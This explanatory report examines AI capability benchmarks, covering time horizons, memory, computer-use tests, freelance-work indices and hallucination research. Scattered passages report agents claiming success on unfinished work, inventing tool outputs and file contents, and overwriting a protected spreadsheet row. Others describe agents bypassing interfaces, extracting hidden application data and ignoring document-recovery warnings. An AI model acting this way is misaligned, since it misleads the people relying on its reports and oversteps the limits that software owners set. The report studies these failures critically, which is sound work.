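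The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. Tasks hardly got harder between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the later gains took less improvement than they appear to on the chart. The gains since early 2025 are more impressive, because every model in the table after GPT-4 has a horizon above 30 minutes.

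Cotra doubts that "time horizon" will still mean much for tasks that take several weeks of full-time work, and the reason follows from METR's rule about tasks that people can divide among themselves. An hour of debugging is hard to divide, but a three-month project usually consists of pieces that different people could do, so an agent that finishes it may never have needed to sustain one line of thought for three months. Cotra also thinks that agents already have horizons of more than 100 hours on software tasks with extremely precise specifications.

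### What happens away from checkable software tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which makes them, in METR's words, much "cleaner" than most paid work. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In a follow-up, they did substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of checking it automatically. METR also found similar exponential growth in other domains, from very different starting points. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model that can handle a week of programming might manage only minutes of another kind of work.

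One likely cause is that companies train their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can tell at once whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

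METR's November update tested this by including tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result would be more informative if we knew what share of human designs the same staff would accept, which may not be high for first drafts. The second result includes a comparison with people, and the task involved reading and weighing a text, which language models might have been expected to do well.

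Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, a trial that Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its own index of general capability. An ordinary adult would fail most of these tasks too, so the trial is poor evidence that the models fall below adult level. It is better evidence that a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short in a particular job, even when the employer also compiles the index.

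In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the horizons seriously mislead people about real work. OpenAI and Google have both released data on the length of tasks that AI completes inside their companies. Naam finds that, at 80% success, task lengths extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam derives the METR-style figures from models' scores on another index. But METR's own remarks about messy work would lead one to expect a gap in this direction. Naam's numbers are strong evidence against reading the chart as a measure of work in general, but much weaker evidence against reading it as a measure of clean software tasks.

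Self-contained tasks also can't credit a model for asking a question, because their instructions already contain everything it needs. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which two models had to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site. GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. OpenAI chose and edited its own demonstrations, so this is only an illustration, but a good employee would also have asked.

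### Why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage

An agent on a METR task works in a single run. It can look back at its earlier work, within limits, and the task doesn't require it to retain what it learned into the following week. The AGI Score measures such retention separately, as long-term memory storage, and GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10.

GPT-5 scores zero because a language model doesn't carry information from one session to the next. Its weights hold what it learned in training and stay fixed while people use it. Its context window holds the current conversation and empties when the session ends, without changing the weights. GPT-5 could read a draft novel and discuss the ending in detail, but in a new session the next day it would have no record of the novel. Every component of the ability requires information to persist, so GPT-5 gets no points for any of them.

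People have no such division. A conversation on Monday has changed a person's brain by Tuesday, without anyone deciding what to save. After a month in an office, a new employee knows which client pays late, whose figures need checking and what the manager means by "soon", and hardly any of this is written down. METR advises comparing its agents with newcomers. The comparison also fits here, perhaps in a way METR didn't intend, because a model without storage doesn't build up this knowledge however long it works there.

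### Windows, notes and weights

Developers can attack the problem in several ways, which preserve different things.

The most direct way to help an AI remember earlier work is to keep the session open and use a longer context window. Everything stays available word for word, so nobody has to guess in advance what will matter. But a window of a million tokens, the fragments of words that models process, holds roughly 750,000 words of English. An agent that read and wrote 20,000 words a day would fill it in under eight working weeks. Well before then, the model would become too expensive to run and have more trouble attending to everything in the window.

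Notes take less computing power and have no obvious limit. The agent writes down what seems important, and software puts the relevant notes back into the window later. Their weakness is that the agent has to predict what it will need. A bookkeeping agent might record that it paid a supplier but leave out the supplier's remark about a discount on the next order. Notes also preserve mistakes. If the agent misunderstands a client in March and writes the misunderstanding down, it will read the note as fact in June. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only brief notes than when it kept its earlier reasoning, which gives some idea of how much relying on notes can hurt performance. Over a year's work, an agent would have far more to select from and more chances to leave out something it needs.

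The third remedy is to change the weights themselves as the system works, which researchers call continual learning. Notes suit facts, but much of what people learn on a job is skill, which is hard to write down. An editor who has worked with a novelist for years can tell at once when a sentence doesn't suit that writer, and no list of rules would let a stranger do the same. Adjusting the weights could in principle produce that kind of learning, but it brings problems that notes avoid. Training a network on new material can damage what it already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Nobody can find and delete one false belief in the weights as they could delete a line in a file. And because millions of people share one set of weights, one customer's secrets could end up in another's answers unless each customer has a separate copy, or at least a separate add-on. A developer that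 tests a model before releasing it has another reason to hesitate, because a model that keeps learning soon differs from the one it tested.

The right memory tests can distinguish between these remedies. In the first, an examiner teaches a system an invented filing code on Monday and asks for it on Friday. Good notes are enough to pass. In the second, the examiner shows the system 200 of a customer's past choices and asks on Friday which of two new designs the customer would prefer. Notes will help only as far as the system managed to put the customer's taste into words. In the third, the examiner teaches the filing code again but announces on Wednesday that part of it has changed. A system that simply stores everything will then have two versions and must work out which one still applies. All three tests need enough intervening material to overflow the context window.

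### What the newest systems carry forward

The leading systems of late 2026 can keep working on a single task far longer than GPT-5 could. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a report by early testers who used more than 20 billion tokens, says that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in one agent thread. If a context window holds a million tokens, a thread that long would fill it thousands of times, so the model must have been summarising or taking notes effectively. Huxiu reports that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor with early access, had the model work on one job for several days. These are users' impressions of work they chose themselves, without a score or a human comparison, but they agree with METR's finding that the time horizon has reached days.

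Neither report shows learning that lasts beyond the task. Huxiu points out that Astra invented a notation for the ARC-AGI-3 games but discarded it after use and could not build on it from one task to the next. A person who had devised a good shorthand for the first game would start the second with an advantage, and after several more games might use it almost without thinking.

Whether this counts against general intelligence depends on the definition. It lowers the AGI Score by up to ten points. Under a definition that requires the ability to learn what people can learn, it rules out most of what an adult learns in a career, because a trade such as electrical work can't be learned in one session. It matters less under an economic definition, because a company can pay someone to write good instructions once and give them to every copy of the system at the start of every day. That works when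 the job changes slowly and someone knows what to write.

### An AI shopkeeper in San Francisco

Running a business for months tests both reliability and memory. Huxiu describes a trial in which an AI ran a small shop in San Francisco on its own, managing human staff. Four months after opening, the shop had lost $62,000. The AI had fallen behind on the rent and approved leave requests indiscriminately, and Huxiu attributes the results to poor judgement.

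Neither task looks difficult. Any current model can explain why a shop should pay its rent, and could work out a staff rota if asked. But the AI running the shop had to do these things unprompted, at the right time, among hundreds of other small matters. Paying rent is partly a problem of remembering to act on a certain date, which a calendar reminder would solve, provided there is money in the account. Managing leave is harder, because each request may be reasonable by itself while the total is too much. A manager sees this only by keeping track of who is already away and how busy the shop will be. An agent that treats every request as a new conversation and tries to be helpful in each would approve too much leave.

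The AI also had no automatic check for its mistakes. When a programming agent breaks something, a failing test usually reveals it within seconds, but a shopkeeper who orders the wrong stock in May might not find out until July, and then has to work out which of many decisions was to blame.

The loss by itself is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't separate the cost of opening a shop in an expensive city from anything the AI lost by running it badly. An adult-level standard should compare the AI with a person who had never run a shop and who started with the same lease, staff and money. Many such people would also lose money in their first four months.

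## Using software tools and operating a computer

An agent operating a computer repeats a short cycle, whether it is running a shop or filing an expense claim. It looks at the state of the computer, takes an action, looks at the result and decides what to do next. Tests of computer use measure how often an agent completes the whole task, which a serious mistake at any step can prevent.

### The action loop and where it breaks

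*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns the cycle into a test that can be run and scored. The agent receives an instruction, such as to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser, and a view of the screen. The view can be a screenshot, a text list of the buttons and fields on display, or both. The agent replies with a line of code that controls the mouse or keyboard, for instance by clicking 300 pixels from the left edge and 540 from the top. Software carries out the action on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset, and returns a new view. The agent can also choose to wait. The run ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or when it reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the first experiments.

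Some business agents work through an application programming interface (API) instead of a screen. An API lets one program send requests to another and get text back. The cycle is the same, except that the agent has to find out which requests the other program accepts.

An agent's view of the screen can be out of date by the time it acts. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026), which introduces a longer and harder successor to the OSWorld benchmark, describes a travel site where a pop-up keeps moving and agents click where its close button used to be. In a talk reported in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Mengqi Yuan, one of the benchmark's creators, compares such agents to a person who shuts her eyes to think and opens them only to act.

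An agent can choose the wrong action because it drops a condition in the instruction, plans around a menu option that doesn't exist, or guesses at a missing fact when it could have asked. It can also carry out an action incorrectly by picking the wrong spot on the screen, and then may not notice that nothing has happened. In one recorded run, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Agents may also stop too early and submit unfinished work, sometimes reporting that all went well.

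Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how common these faults are. They examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks, judged 122 of them genuine, and looked for the earliest mistake that made each run fail. Checking and feedback accounted for 39.3% of the genuine failures, planning for 35.2%, and carrying out actions for only 13.9%. The most common single mistake, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. These percentages are approximate, because the two AI models that labelled every run agreed only moderately about causes, and people had to settle the disagreements. Still, they suggest a change since 2024, when Xie and colleagues found that agents struggled mainly to locate things on the screen and to use unfamiliar programs.

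### How small errors compound

If an agent gets each action right 99% of the time and any mistake is fatal, its chance of getting through 100 actions is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. People also click the wrong thing, but they usually finish anyway, because they see that the wrong window has opened and close it. Let *e* be the chance of an error on each action, *c* the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs, and *n* the number of actions. Then

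P(success) = (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*

The table gives the result for an error rate of 1%. Agents take about thirty actions on a task in the original OSWorld and typically several hundred in OSWorld 2.0.

| Share of errors repaired | 30 actions | 100 actions | 300 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| Half | 86% | 61% | 22% |
| Nine in ten | 97% | 90% | 74% |

Under this formula, repairing half of the errors has the same effect as making half as many. The formula also shows how accurate agents already were by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time on OSWorld 2.0, averaged 318 actions per task and finished 13.9% of the tasks. An agent with a constant rate of fatal errors would have to get 99.4% of its actions right to match that result, and 99.9% to finish 72% of the tasks. These equivalents are only rough, because real errors cluster in the harder tasks.

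Agents seem to do little to repair their mistakes. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the models it analysed spent less than 7% of their effort on detecting and fixing their own mistakes, even though the best of them completed only about a fifth of the tasks. Some mistakes, such as sending a client the wrong email, can't be undone, so an agent has to check for them before it acts.

### What 72% means on OSWorld

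The original OSWorld has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, in programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. A little over a quarter involve more than one program. Thirty are impossible, for example because the program lacks the requested feature, and an agent passes these only by reporting that they are impossible. After each run, a script checks the final state of the machine, such as whether the browser's cookies have been deleted or a spreadsheet holds the right values, but not the steps the agent took.

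The human baseline on OSWorld is 72.36%, set by computer science students who had basic software skills but had never used the programs or seen the tasks. They took a median of 112 seconds per task and scored between 70% and 75% in every category of software. The best agent in the original paper scored 12.24%. In June 2026, R&D World listed five leading models at 78.7% to 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark.

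So the models have overtaken a group of technically minded beginners. Someone who had used the same spreadsheet at work for a year would probably beat the students, while adults in general might do worse. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes fixing more than 300 problems, including vague instructions, changed websites and scripts that rejected correct answers, but it kept the 72% human baseline from the original study. Those problems may have caused some of the students' failures. The students would probably score higher on the repaired test, and the models' lead would shrink.

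Epoch AI reviewed the tasks one by one and found further problems. Most are simple, with a median of six clicks or keystrokes, and about 10% have serious errors. Many instructions are so ambiguous that the hardest part is guessing what the writer meant. One task is to align "the first textbox" on a slide, which could mean moving the box or only the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether anyone could fairly be expected to know which was meant. Guessing what a user means is useful in an assistant, but it is a different skill from operating a program.

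The scoring scripts are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. Dong and colleagues checked 57 recorded OSWorld failures and found that ten were scored wrongly. In eight, the agent had found a valid solution that the script didn't accept. The other two were broken tasks, such as a request for the battery percentage on a machine without battery data. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how many passes were undeserved. Epoch AI describes a task that asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit", where the script would pass an agent that shrank the page until it was unreadable.

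### OSWorld 2.0 has no human baseline

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, about 48 times as long as tasks in the original OSWorld. In one task, an expense claim, the agent has to read the company's policy, pick the right amount from a receipt that shows several, match it to a bank charge, and find an employee number in an earlier claim. While it works, an email arrives that changes one of the figures. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent can ask a simulated user, played by another AI model, which the original benchmark didn't allow.

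The scoring also differs. Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, weighted by importance. The partial score is the average credit earned across tasks, while the completion rate is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a completion rate of zero. In the original results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks.

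XLANG Lab had two people work through every task to confirm that it was possible, and it published estimates of how long a skilled person takes, but it reported no human success rate. So although a score of 72% matches the students on the original OSWorld, it can't be called human level on OSWorld 2.0, because nobody knows what people would score under the same rules. A careful office worker might well miss one of 27 checkpoints in an hour and a half and so fail the task, yet still earn nearly all the partial credit.

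Tasks that people do without thinking, such as closing a moving pop-up, can also be hard for an agent. Of the tasks that a skilled person can finish in under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents in the paper and 44.4% were hard.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that work without internet access. The score includes partial credit, so it isn't the percentage of tasks Astra completed. On version 2.1 of the same subset, also with partial credit, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 79.5% for Astra. Changes in the test or its settings may account for all of the seven-point difference between Astra's two scores, so about ten points is a fairer estimate of Fable 5.2's lead over Astra than seventeen.

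Completion rates are harder to find. Snorkel AI reports a rate above 45% for Claude Fable 5.1, more than twice the best result in the June paper. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), a page on a site that collects scores, lists 41.7% for the same model. The figures may differ because Anthropic's own report on Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading, according to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement. By either figure, the model got at least one thing wrong in more than half of the jobs.

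### Business requests and professional tasks

In *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), agents work without a screen. Its tasks are based on patterns of work on Zapier, a service that connects business programs. An agent might have to update a customer's record, book a meeting and notify a colleague, all while following a company policy. *ShellBench* (2026) describes a public set of 600 such tasks across 47 simulated programs, which contain some deliberately misleading records. According to *AssetForge* (2026), the agent may reply at most 50 times and has three tools: one to look up which requests a program accepts, one to send them and one to encode data. The official score counts a task only if the agent completes it in full on the first attempt.

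The best models scored below 10% on this test in April 2026. Astra reached 41.4% in September, and Anthropic's November table lists Fable 5.2 at 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%. Very few ordinary adults can write API requests, so most would score close to zero, although many could do the same work through the programs' normal screens. A fair human baseline would let them use those screens.

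*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a benchmark of more than 1,000 professional tasks in 55 fields, written with over 250 industry experts and all with verifiable outcomes. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, only 34% of the benchmark's public tasks use graphical software as the main tool, so the test depends more on commands, files and code than on clicking. The benchmark's own paper found that agents fully passed an average of less than 1% of tasks in the hardest tier. OpenAI reports scores on the benchmark of 59.3% for Astra and 55.5% for Claude Opus 5. These scores are consistent with the paper's result because the 1% is an average over many systems on the hardest tasks alone. OpenAI's table marks its OSWorld figure as a partial score but doesn't specify a tier or a scoring rule for Agents' Last Exam.

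Astra's scores of 72.6%, 41.4% and 59.3% therefore don't rank the three kinds of work by difficulty. Much of the gap between OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench could come from their different scoring rules alone. An agent that enters nine records correctly and one incorrectly gets most of the credit under one rule and none under the other.

### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients paid freelancers to do. In one example from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, plus realistic pictures of it in two kinds of gold. Another client wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voice. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects in which they rate the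 AI's work at least as good.

When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

| System | Score on the Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

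The last three figures come from Anthropic and the others from the Center for AI Safety. The harness improved along with the models. For the tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The second agent handles the repair step in the compounding formula, and the Center for AI Safety found it especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

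Human judges are expensive, so the Center also tried an automated judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human judges. Judging a 3D project requires opening it in the right program and inspecting the model, the kind of skill that the tested agents lack. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, but the 3D model itself was misshapen and had no surface textures.

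The index holds AI to the standard of a paid professional. Most adults have never opened a 3D modelling program and would score far below Fable 5.2's 41.3% on these projects. No single professional would do well across the whole index either, since few architects, for example, can animate an advertisement. The index is therefore much too hard to test whether AI matches an average adult, and a low score is not good evidence that it doesn't.

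Human parity on the index is also below 100%. If judges always had to prefer one piece of work, two equally good professionals would each win half the time. Allowing ties would raise both scores, by an amount that depends on how often judges declare a tie. A second set of professionals would need to do the same projects and be scored to show how far 41.3% is from professional level.

### Speed and cost

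Early agents were slow. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that they spent 75% to 94% of their time calling a language model to plan the next step or reflect on the last one, and that these calls took longer as a task went on. A later version of the paper reports that agents took tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few minutes.

By September 2026 the leading agents were probably faster than people at long tasks. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, down from 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A skilled person takes a median of about 96 minutes, but finishes the task. Astra earns less than three-quarters of the credit on average, so someone then has to find out what is wrong, and if that takes an hour, the agent has saved no time.

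Cost per attempt alone can mislead for the same reason, and Dong and colleagues recommend also reporting the cost per verified success. In the June results, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and completed 20.6%, or roughly $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 cost about $25.50 per task and completed 13%, or $196 per completed task. A person who took 1.6 hours would have to charge more than $120 an hour to cost as much as GPT-5.5. This comparison favors the agents, because they mostly completed the shorter tasks. However, completion rates have since doubled, and Anthropic charges a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1. Agents may already be cheaper than people for jobs where a program can check the results and discard the failures.

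### Whether code counts

An agent asked to fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet can click through them or write a short script that fills them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, the window for typed commands, and that in another 30% code can replace much of the clicking. On the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, file and API operations, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the visible interface. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent built to use both code and the interface, whereas most of the official comparison systems rely on mouse and keyboard actions.

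There is a good case for counting an AI that fills in a spreadsheet with a script as matching a person. An employer wants the cells filled correctly, and people who can program use scripts for the same job. Similarly, an accountant who writes a formula instead of adding up a column by hand is not considered to be cheating. Burnell and colleagues treat workarounds in general the same way.

The case is weaker when the result depends on something that the code bypasses. In a purchasing task on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the new purchases below it. Opus 4.7, working through the visible program, kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval that had arrived by message. Code can also bypass limits that the software's owner intended. Across 216 runs by these two models, agents bypassed the visible interface in about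 a third and extracted hidden data from inside applications in about 14%. One agent repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. An employee who did that on a colleague's computer would be expected to justify it, even if the final file was right.

OpenAI reports that on its internal test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Astra's misbehaviour rate was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

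A computer-use score earned largely through code shows that an agent can get the work done where it has access to files and commands. Much of what adults do on a computer takes place in old company portals and other programs that offer no such access. Only a test that withholds file and command access can show whether the agent could do that work too.

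## Hallucination and knowing what one does not know

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Most are ordinary errors, such as a wrong date or an invented book title, but computer-use agents also sometimes report that they have finished a job when they haven't. *A Definition of AGI* gives four points for avoiding hallucinations, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got none of them. One of the paper's sample prompts is a question about the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign. Napoleon never campaigned there, so a system passes only by pointing that out.

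### Facts without a pattern

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, none of them in the right season.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has processed enough text rarely misspells a word. Birthdays follow none. Thousands of other people's birthdays are no help in working out Kalai's, and a model can give the right date only if it has stored it. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the errors of a model fresh from pretraining. In simplified form it is

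error rate ≥ *s* − *δ* − small corrections

Here *s* is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Counting facts that appear once is based on an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has made 100 sightings, and 20 were of species she has seen only once. The chance that her next bird belongs to a species new to her is about 20%. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training data indicates how many do not appear at all. If someone's birthday is missing from the data, the model still produces a date, because sentences about birthdays usually contain one.

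Hallucination happens even if every sentence in the training data is true, but it isn't inevitable for AI systems in general. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a fixed table of answers would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to any question they couldn't answer.

Not all errors come from missing knowledge. Over ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because models process words in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Better reasoning can therefore fix a miscount, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

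### Grading that rewards a guess

Developers train their models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination, and then compare them on benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both answer 60 correctly without guessing, and a guess at any of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right. The model that answers "I don't know" to those 40 scores 60, while the one that guesses scores about 70. A developer that keeps whichever version scores higher will keep the one that guesses.

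Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold that the examiner chooses. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should decline. In the 100-question test, the guesser would score 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, and the careful model would still score 60.

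Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties of this kind. Students who know the penalty can work out when guessing is worthwhile.

The argument about grading is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, mainly the survey of benchmarks rather than an experiment that trained the same model under both rules. Kalai and colleagues also reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and less closely afterwards. That fits their account, although reinforcement learning changes many things at once.

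### Accuracy, wrong answers and calibration

Headlines about hallucination often conflate accuracy, error rate and calibration. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a system answers correctly. The error rate is the share it answers wrongly, and the two may not add up to 100% because the system may decline some questions. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. For example, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of those days. A well-calibrated system can still be wrong often, provided that it expresses the right amount of doubt.

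SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark, asks highly specific questions that a model must answer without the internet. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of them. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this later model answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified correctly, compared with about 46% for Claude Opus 4.6. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show how many of the remaining 29.8% the model got wrong and how many it declined to answer.

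A newer benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), reports these separately. An AI agent wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models get no tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. In one question, models must give the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton, so 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as wrong.

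The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. The table gives three results from November 2025 and a recent one from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some figures are calculated from others, and the last column leaves out partly correct answers.

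| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 | 26% | 42% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 | about 49% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | about 57% | 87% |

Fable 5.2 would give far fewer false answers than Claude 4.5 Haiku to the same questions, even though its hallucination rate is higher. Its rate is high because it misses so few questions and answers most of those wrongly instead of declining. A rate of 57% also doesn't prove that Fable is overconfident. In Kalai's formula, a one-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of 50%, so a model maximising its net score should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Even a perfectly calibrated model that is 60% sure of each answer in a set will get 40% of them wrong.

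A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest at 8%, presumably because it declines to answer most questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4%, which is more impressive in a leading model, but its net score is no higher than 64, so it answers at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. If a wrong answer lost nine times as many, Fable's score would be 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 and Gemini would almost certainly beat it, unless Fable became more cautious when told of the penalty.

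The best net scores have risen quickly. Claude 4.1 Opus led in November 2025 with 4.8. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page had Gemini 3.1 Pro in front with 33, and a later version had GPT-6 Astra at 44. Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a harder set, from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that were too easy. Models score almost the same on the public and private questions, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the rise.

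More knowledge accounts for much of it. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on accuracy and on the overall index but 15th at avoiding wrong answers. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is about the same.

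### What search fixes and what it hides

Search is the obvious remedy for errors about rare facts, since a model that can look up a birthday doesn't need to have stored it. According to OpenAI figures reported in *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), browsing roughly halved the share of GPT-5.2 responses with incorrect information, from up to 10.9% to 5.8%.

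It left the other half for several reasons. Kalai and colleagues note that a grading system that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful, and that search doesn't help with miscalculation. The model also has to recognise when it needs to search, and Jackson and colleagues argue that a model with poor awareness of its own knowledge will search unnecessarily and fail to search when it needs to. The model may also need some knowledge to search well, such as what an acronym stands for.

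People have the same difficulty. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with PhDs correctly answer 65% of the hard science questions in GPQA Diamond, while skilled people from outside the field answer 34% correctly, even with web access.

*A Definition of AGI* counts search among the capability contortions that hide a weak memory, and warns that depending on search could become a fundamental liability. The warning is most convincing for facts that nobody has published. If a supplier changed a delivery date by telephone yesterday, a search will not find the new date. A model that seemed reliable only because the web contained the answers may then make one up.

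The complaint is less convincing for published facts. Clients expect a lawyer to look up statutes, and part of her skill is recognising which points to check. A fair test of an AI system would therefore allow it to search, include some questions whose answers can't be found, and measure whether it looks things up when it should and reports when it has found nothing.

### Invented files and false reports of success

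When an email is missing its attachment, an office worker asks the sender for it, but some models have described the missing file instead. Anthropic tests for this with prompts that refer to missing attachments, contain unfilled blanks, or call for a tool the model doesn't have.

Claude Opus 4.6 avoided hallucinating in only 26.0% of the prompts that called for an unavailable tool, compared with 84.8% for Mythos Preview and 89.5% for Opus 4.7. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that earlier Claude models often wrote out both a command and its result, as though a real database had returned it. On prompts involving missing files and details, Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating 93.8% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 91.8% of the time.

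The remaining failure rates for Opus 4.7 aren't comparable to OpenAI's 5.8% to 10.9%, although the news article on the model calls them similar. Anthropic designed its prompts to provoke this particular error, so its rates measure what happens when a file is missing and are a poor guide to how often the model makes mistakes in ordinary use.

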